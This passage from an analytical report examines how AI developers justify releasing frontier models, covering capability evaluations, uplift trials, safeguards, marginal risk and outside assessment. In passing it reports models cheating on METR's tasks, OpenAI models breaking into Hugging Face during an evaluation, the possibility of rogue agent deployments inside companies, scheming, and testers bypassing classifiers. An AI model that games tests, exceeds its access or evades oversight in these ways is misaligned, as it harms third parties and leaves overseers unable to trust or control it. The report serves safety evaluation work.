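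| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR's standard method counts the runs in which the model cheated as failures, and it gives the only figure that looks reassuring. But cheating on a task doesn't show that the model would have failed an honest attempt. Counting these runs as successes can overstate the model's ability, because stealing the answer to a long programming task doesn't show that it can do the programming. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been the most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

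METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, neither of which suggested that the model was far ahead of its rivals.

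That conclusion was probably right, but the argument for it had changed. METR was now inferring inability mainly from the developer's own scores and an expectation that progress would be gradual, rather than from failures it had observed. A safety test matters most when ability jumps suddenly, and the trend would be misleading in that case.

### The rising cost of a useful test

Harder tasks would restore the upper bound for a while, but they cost more. GPQA cost about $100,000 to create, which surprised many academics at the time. If METR added 50 software tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, and had two people complete each one for comparison, these human baselines would require 3,200 hours of specialist work. They would probably cost more than $1 million, not counting the design of the tasks. The cost rises in proportion to the length of the tasks, so the same baselines for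 50 64-hour tasks would probably cost more than $2 million.

Time is as much of a problem as money, because someone has to write the tasks and the people who attempt them need several working days for each. Models may saturate a test before it is ready. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how quickly models improved on FrontierMath after it appeared in late 2024. The mathematician Terence Tao expected its problems to resist AI for several years. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them at first, but within a few months OpenAI's o3 solved 25.2%.

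Developers have responded by relying more on people. Anthropic assessed the biological risks of Claude Mythos Preview with expert red-teaming and two uplift trials as well as automated tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons depended heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

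The main practical advantage of proof by non-example is that it saves time, but it saves none for models that score above the limits. In the earlier example, a two-day screen that cleared 80% of models reduced the average from 20 days to 6. If every model in a series scores above the limits, the screen clears none, and the average becomes 2 + 20, or 22 days. The developer would do better to skip the screen and start with the full evaluation.

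Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident as a sign of the growing risks from capable systems.

### What "older" means now

In 2024, a model that was a year behind the frontier was almost certainly below every threshold, because the frontier models themselves were. This is no longer true. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, both from mid-2025, were old by industry standards by December 2026. But their developers had never ruled out biological risk and had relied on safeguards to release them. The models did not become less capable as newer ones overtook them.

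If the best models crossed a threshold at date *T*, then at a later date *D* a model's lag behind the frontier suggests safety only if it is longer than *D* − *T*, the time since the crossing. The following table uses the dates of the developers' decisions as rough crossing dates.

| Threshold | Approximate crossing | Lag needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic's ASL-3, biology | May 2025 | 19 months |
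| OpenAI's High, cybersecurity | February 2026 | 10 months |
| OpenAI's Critical, cybersecurity | September 2026 | 3 months |

These lags grow by a month every month. They are only a rough guide, because Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds differently, and the first two dates record when a developer stopped being sure its models were below the threshold, which may be earlier than the true crossing. A small model can also have an unusual mix of skills. But the table shows why "a year behind" is no longer a safety argument on its own. In December 2026, a model equal to the frontier of December 2025 would probably be below the High threshold for cybersecurity but quite possibly above the ASL-3 threshold for biology.

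The same problem affects newly trained models that only match what a company already sells. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Like a comparison under the EU Code, this is a claim about added risk, and it would still be true if both models were dangerous.

Anthropic now uses older models to answer requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, according to Help Net Security. Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers the biology requests. This makes sense if the older model would give an attacker less help than the newest one, which is a much weaker condition than being unable to help. Both fallback models were six months old or less at the time.

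### Inability claims that survive

The argument still works for thresholds that models haven't reached. Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into CB-1, which concerns known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns novel ones. In June 2026, it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged it to be below CB-2. Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

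It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November, partly on the basis of an exercise in which teams of experts used the model for up to 16 hours. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one scenario, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in the time allowed without the model. In the other, on rare earths, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

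But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model often misjudged how new an idea was and which technical details mattered. The exercise therefore shows that a model can be very useful to experts and still fail at something a novel weapon would require. The case that Claude Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 is even stronger, because it saved experts less time on the same kind of exercise.

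Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it. This old complaint about missing criteria is more serious near a threshold, because a series of modest improvements could carry a model across without any single result standing out. The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer wording requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new standard seems harder to meet, and a developer that raises the level of ability that counts can claim for longer that its models fall short of it.

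Claims about AI research are even more contested. Mowshowitz rejected Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 was below the company's threshold for accelerating AI development. He cited a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, but he considered the two models reasonably close in ability.

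Inability claims are easier to defend for small or specialised models, though developers of open models often make the weaker claim that their model adds little to the dangerous capability already available. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses a programming model that scored 78.1% on WMDP's biology questions, while three other open models scored between 83.2% and 86.4%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam a score of 62.4% on the chemistry questions, compared with 78.2% for GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring model in its comparison. The report concludes that Beam does not materially add to the biological-weapons capability already available from open models, citing agent tests, refusals and human-uplift evidence as well as knowledge tests.

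Random guessing on WMDP's four-option questions gives 25%, so both models have learned much of the material. A score near 25% would be evidence of inability if evaluators had trained the model to do its best. The 62.4% score supports only the claim that an attacker could already download a better model, and that claim becomes easier to make whenever another developer releases a stronger open model.

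## What developers argue when a model passes the tests

A developer whose model does well on dangerous-capability tests needs a different argument for releasing it. Developers have used four, often in combination, and the table compares them with the inability argument.

| Argument | Claim | Evidence | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't do what an attacker needs | Failed tests, with strong elicitation | Days for a screen, weeks for a full evaluation | Unavailable once the model passes |
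| Small uplift | People achieve little more with the model than without it | Randomised trials on realistic tasks | $1.9 million and over a year for a large laboratory trial | The models and users tested may differ from those that matter |
| Safeguards | Attackers can't get dangerous help from the model | Attempts to defeat the filters, and evidence of security against theft | Months of engineering, constant monitoring and blocked harmless requests | A bypass or theft exposes the full capability |
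| Little added risk | Attackers could do as much with what they already have | Comparison with existing models and the internet | Low, if the other models are available to test | The existing models may be dangerous, and small increases add up |
| Expert judgement | Informed people consider the risk acceptable | Surveys, forecasts and outside reviews | A few hours for a survey, weeks or months for a review | The experts may be mistaken, biased or poorly informed |

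### Small uplift in practice

A model can answer virology questions better than a virologist and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. A developer needs an uplift study to show this.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked alone, with almost no instruction, on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and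 producing a common laboratory virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). But 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial help.

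The trial was also less sensitive than planned because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A developer can therefore cite the trial as evidence against a very large effect, but not against a doubling of the odds.

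Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little biology experience on difficult questions and design problems, which they worked on for up to 13 hours. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Both studies used models from about the same period, so the difference is probably due largely to the laboratory work. Participants in both groups of Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

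But a lack of practical skill was only part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most of them failed at the bench. The transcripts and notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several DNA fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right fragments and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

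Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. If a newer model had guided all 60 people who requested materials to a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded in the lab, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. This estimate is generous, since the people who chose the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work, but it shows how quickly a finding of small uplift could go out of date.

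Users may also get better at working with models. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model can't diagnose a dish of dying cells without seeing it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

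A trial with novices also leaves out the people who may benefit most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology could gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. And a trial measures the average effect on ordinary volunteers, but one unusually able and determined person might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

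The obvious remedy is to repeat the trial with new models and other kinds of users. According to METR (2026), a post by one of the people who ran the first trial, it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. The post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks still predict real uplift, and using benchmarks to assess each model in between. It estimates that the LAB-Bench benchmark cost $2.9 million to create, so money may be less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such trials. Trials with teams of experts would be harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

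The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, so it doesn't work for models whose weights are public.

Active Site, the nonprofit behind the first trial, expects to have data from a new novice study in 2026, according to MATS's *Active Site*, a research fellowship notice. The study's results don't appear to be public yet. Active Site also wants to use the combined data to predict how participants would have done with a different model. If the predictions were accurate, one trial could provide evidence about models released after it ended.

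### Safeguards against misuse

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman criticised AI companies' claims that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Later that year, he wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The companies argued instead that extremists couldn't use those capabilities. This argument requires both that the company can stop misuse through its own service and that nobody can steal the weights and run the model elsewhere.

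The main evidence for the first claim concerns classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. A company can describe how its classifiers work and report how often testers got past them. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published reasonable plans and decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, though not a complete safety case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI reported that its model answered no more than 1% of harmful requests even when testers tried to bypass its refusals. Stein-Perlman doubted this because the model answered direct questions about making a chemical weapon, though he allowed that xAI might have intended its safeguards to be narrow.

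He was less impressed by the evidence on theft. He judged the companies on a security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which the highest level, SL5, means security against the most capable states. He thought the models of 2025 needed SL3, because criminals might steal and publish their weights. Google DeepMind claimed only SL2. OpenAI said it had reduced the risk enough but gave no details. xAI claimed to be secure against non-state attackers, which he found very implausible. Anthropic claimed protection against organised criminals and corporate spies, but its standard did not cover many insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. An outsider who hacked one of those insiders might get the same access.

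The argument for safeguards has the same logical weakness as proof by non-example. A developer's testers try to get past the filters and fail, and the developer infers that attackers can't get past them either. As with dangerous-capability tests, a run of failures can't rule out a small success rate, which a persistent attacker could exploit. The tests also cover only the methods the testers thought of.

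Monitoring can make up for some of this. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the filters, and the developer has a 20% chance of closing the user's account after each blocked attempt. The user then has about a 5% chance of getting through before losing the account. This protection depends on stopping banned users from opening new accounts, and it disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

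In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both good and bad uses, despite the safeguards of mid-2025. This is only moderate evidence against safeguards, because the participants were answering benchmark questions, which a filter might rightly allow, and only 11% of them used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under its stricter ASL-3 standard.

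METR's post estimates that recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to build, and advises companies to start before a trial shows that they need them. Early use also gives developers time to reduce the number of harmless scientific questions the classifiers block.

Some protection has to come from outside the AI companies. In Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop a weapon with AI. It recommends combining limits on access to models with screening of the materials an attacker would need, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

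### Little added risk

A developer can also concede that its model is dangerous but argue that releasing it adds little to the existing risk. This is the marginal-risk argument, and OpenAI used a version of it for gpt-oss. The developer supports the argument by comparing the model with what attackers could use instead, so the conclusion depends on which alternatives the developer chooses.

In a hypothetical example, 5% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, 20% with an existing open model and 22% with a new model. Novices using the new model are 4.4 times as likely to succeed as those using the internet alone, but only 1.1 times as likely as those using the existing model. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used people without AI as their comparison group, which is right for measuring how much AI helps. A developer making the marginal-risk argument would instead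 compare its model with the best alternative already available.

The argument can be sound for a single release. If anyone can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, withholding another won't stop an attacker. But if the existing model is available only through a company that filters requests and closes suspicious accounts, publishing the weights of an equally capable model adds a great deal to what an attacker can do.

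The main objection is that many small increases can add up to a large one. If each release raises the risk by 5% over the last, the risk doubles after about 15 releases, and no developer has to admit to adding more than 5%. Competition makes this easier, because each company can point to its rival's latest model.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI could complete Hong and colleagues' core tasks, 0.7% if 25% could, and 1.3% if 50% could. By these forecasts, if models raised that share from 5% to 50% in nine equal steps, each step would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the risk, but all nine together would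 make such an outbreak more than four times as likely.

Defenders can reply that no single developer can prevent this by holding back, since others will take the same steps. That may be true, but it is a better reason for an industry-wide limit than for each release. Developers could also measure added risk against a fixed date, such as the start of 2024, so that earlier increases still counted. An older model only slightly more capable than the models of that date would often do well in this comparison, but its developer would then be close to making an inability argument again.

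### The judgement of informed people

When tests no longer settle the question, a developer can ask experts. Anthropic, for example, surveyed its own researchers about Claude Opus 4.6, but outsiders could not check the answers.

Forecasters can include people who don't work for the developer. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial before they were known.

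| Median prediction for completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work and made the worst predictions, though the groups were small. Everyone erred in the cautious direction this time, expecting AI to help more than it did. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

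The new forecasts could instead be too low. The forecasters now expect only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected. If laboratory uplift also rises faster than expected, a developer that relies on these forecasts will underestimate the danger.

Outside assessors can do better when companies give them access that outsiders normally lack. The most ambitious attempt so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information, including how the companies used those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies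 plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without people knowing.

The assessors did not make a finding of safety, which is some evidence that they were free to reach unwelcome conclusions. The pilot concerned agents that harm or evade the company running them, so it doesn't show whether a public model could help someone build a weapon. A developer would need a separate review to assess that.

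The companies still had some influence over the evidence. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each company a private report and let it approve which non-public evidence METR could use. But *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* points out that the companies had no right to approve the final report. This was an improvement on METR's review of gpt-oss, where OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR also stated that, except where noted, the companies had not withheld from publication anything important to its conclusions.

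METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies have given it access to models and free use of them. An assessor that needs a company's permission to assess its models again next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A legal right of access would reduce this problem.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and question its developers, instead of getting a few days with a nearly finished product. It is unclear how far either company has kept its promise. METR's pilot took place months earlier, so it shows that companies can give outsiders this kind of access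 for a short time, but not that they have made it permanent.

### Whether companies can make a strong case at all

Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies will ever make a high-assurance safety case for AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost all intellectual work. Such a case would be a thorough argument, open to inspection, that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low. One of them suggests limiting that risk to 0.25% over a company's lifetime, and gives companies less than a 20% chance of making such a case if they build AI this capable within four years.

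The sceptic's first reason is that the company would have to protect the weights against the best hackers of the most capable states, which no company is likely to manage in that time. The second is scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Even if nearly all the evidence were favourable, the sceptic expects there would still be about a 3% chance that the model is scheming, 12 times the limit. Waiting for better evidence could take many years, and the company would lose its place among the leaders. The sceptic therefore expects companies to continue without such a case, and thinks a more responsible company might be right to do so if stopping would leave the field to less careful rivals.

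The best reply is that AI itself could do much of the missing work. Suppose safety researchers had one year with systems that tripled their output and another with systems that multiplied it by ten. The sceptic calculates that this would add about six years of research, even if delays and other difficulties halved the benefit. But about five of those years would come from the more powerful systems, and the company would first need good reason to believe that these weren't sabotaging the research. The inability argument might be enough to justify using the weaker systems for this work, but it is much less likely to justify using the more powerful ones.

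A company could also try to show only that the risk is below 5%. The sceptic considers this more feasible, though it would still require very strong security, but doubts that a company would stop if it couldn't show this. An assessment that found a 5% risk could still help a government or the public decide whether the company should continue.
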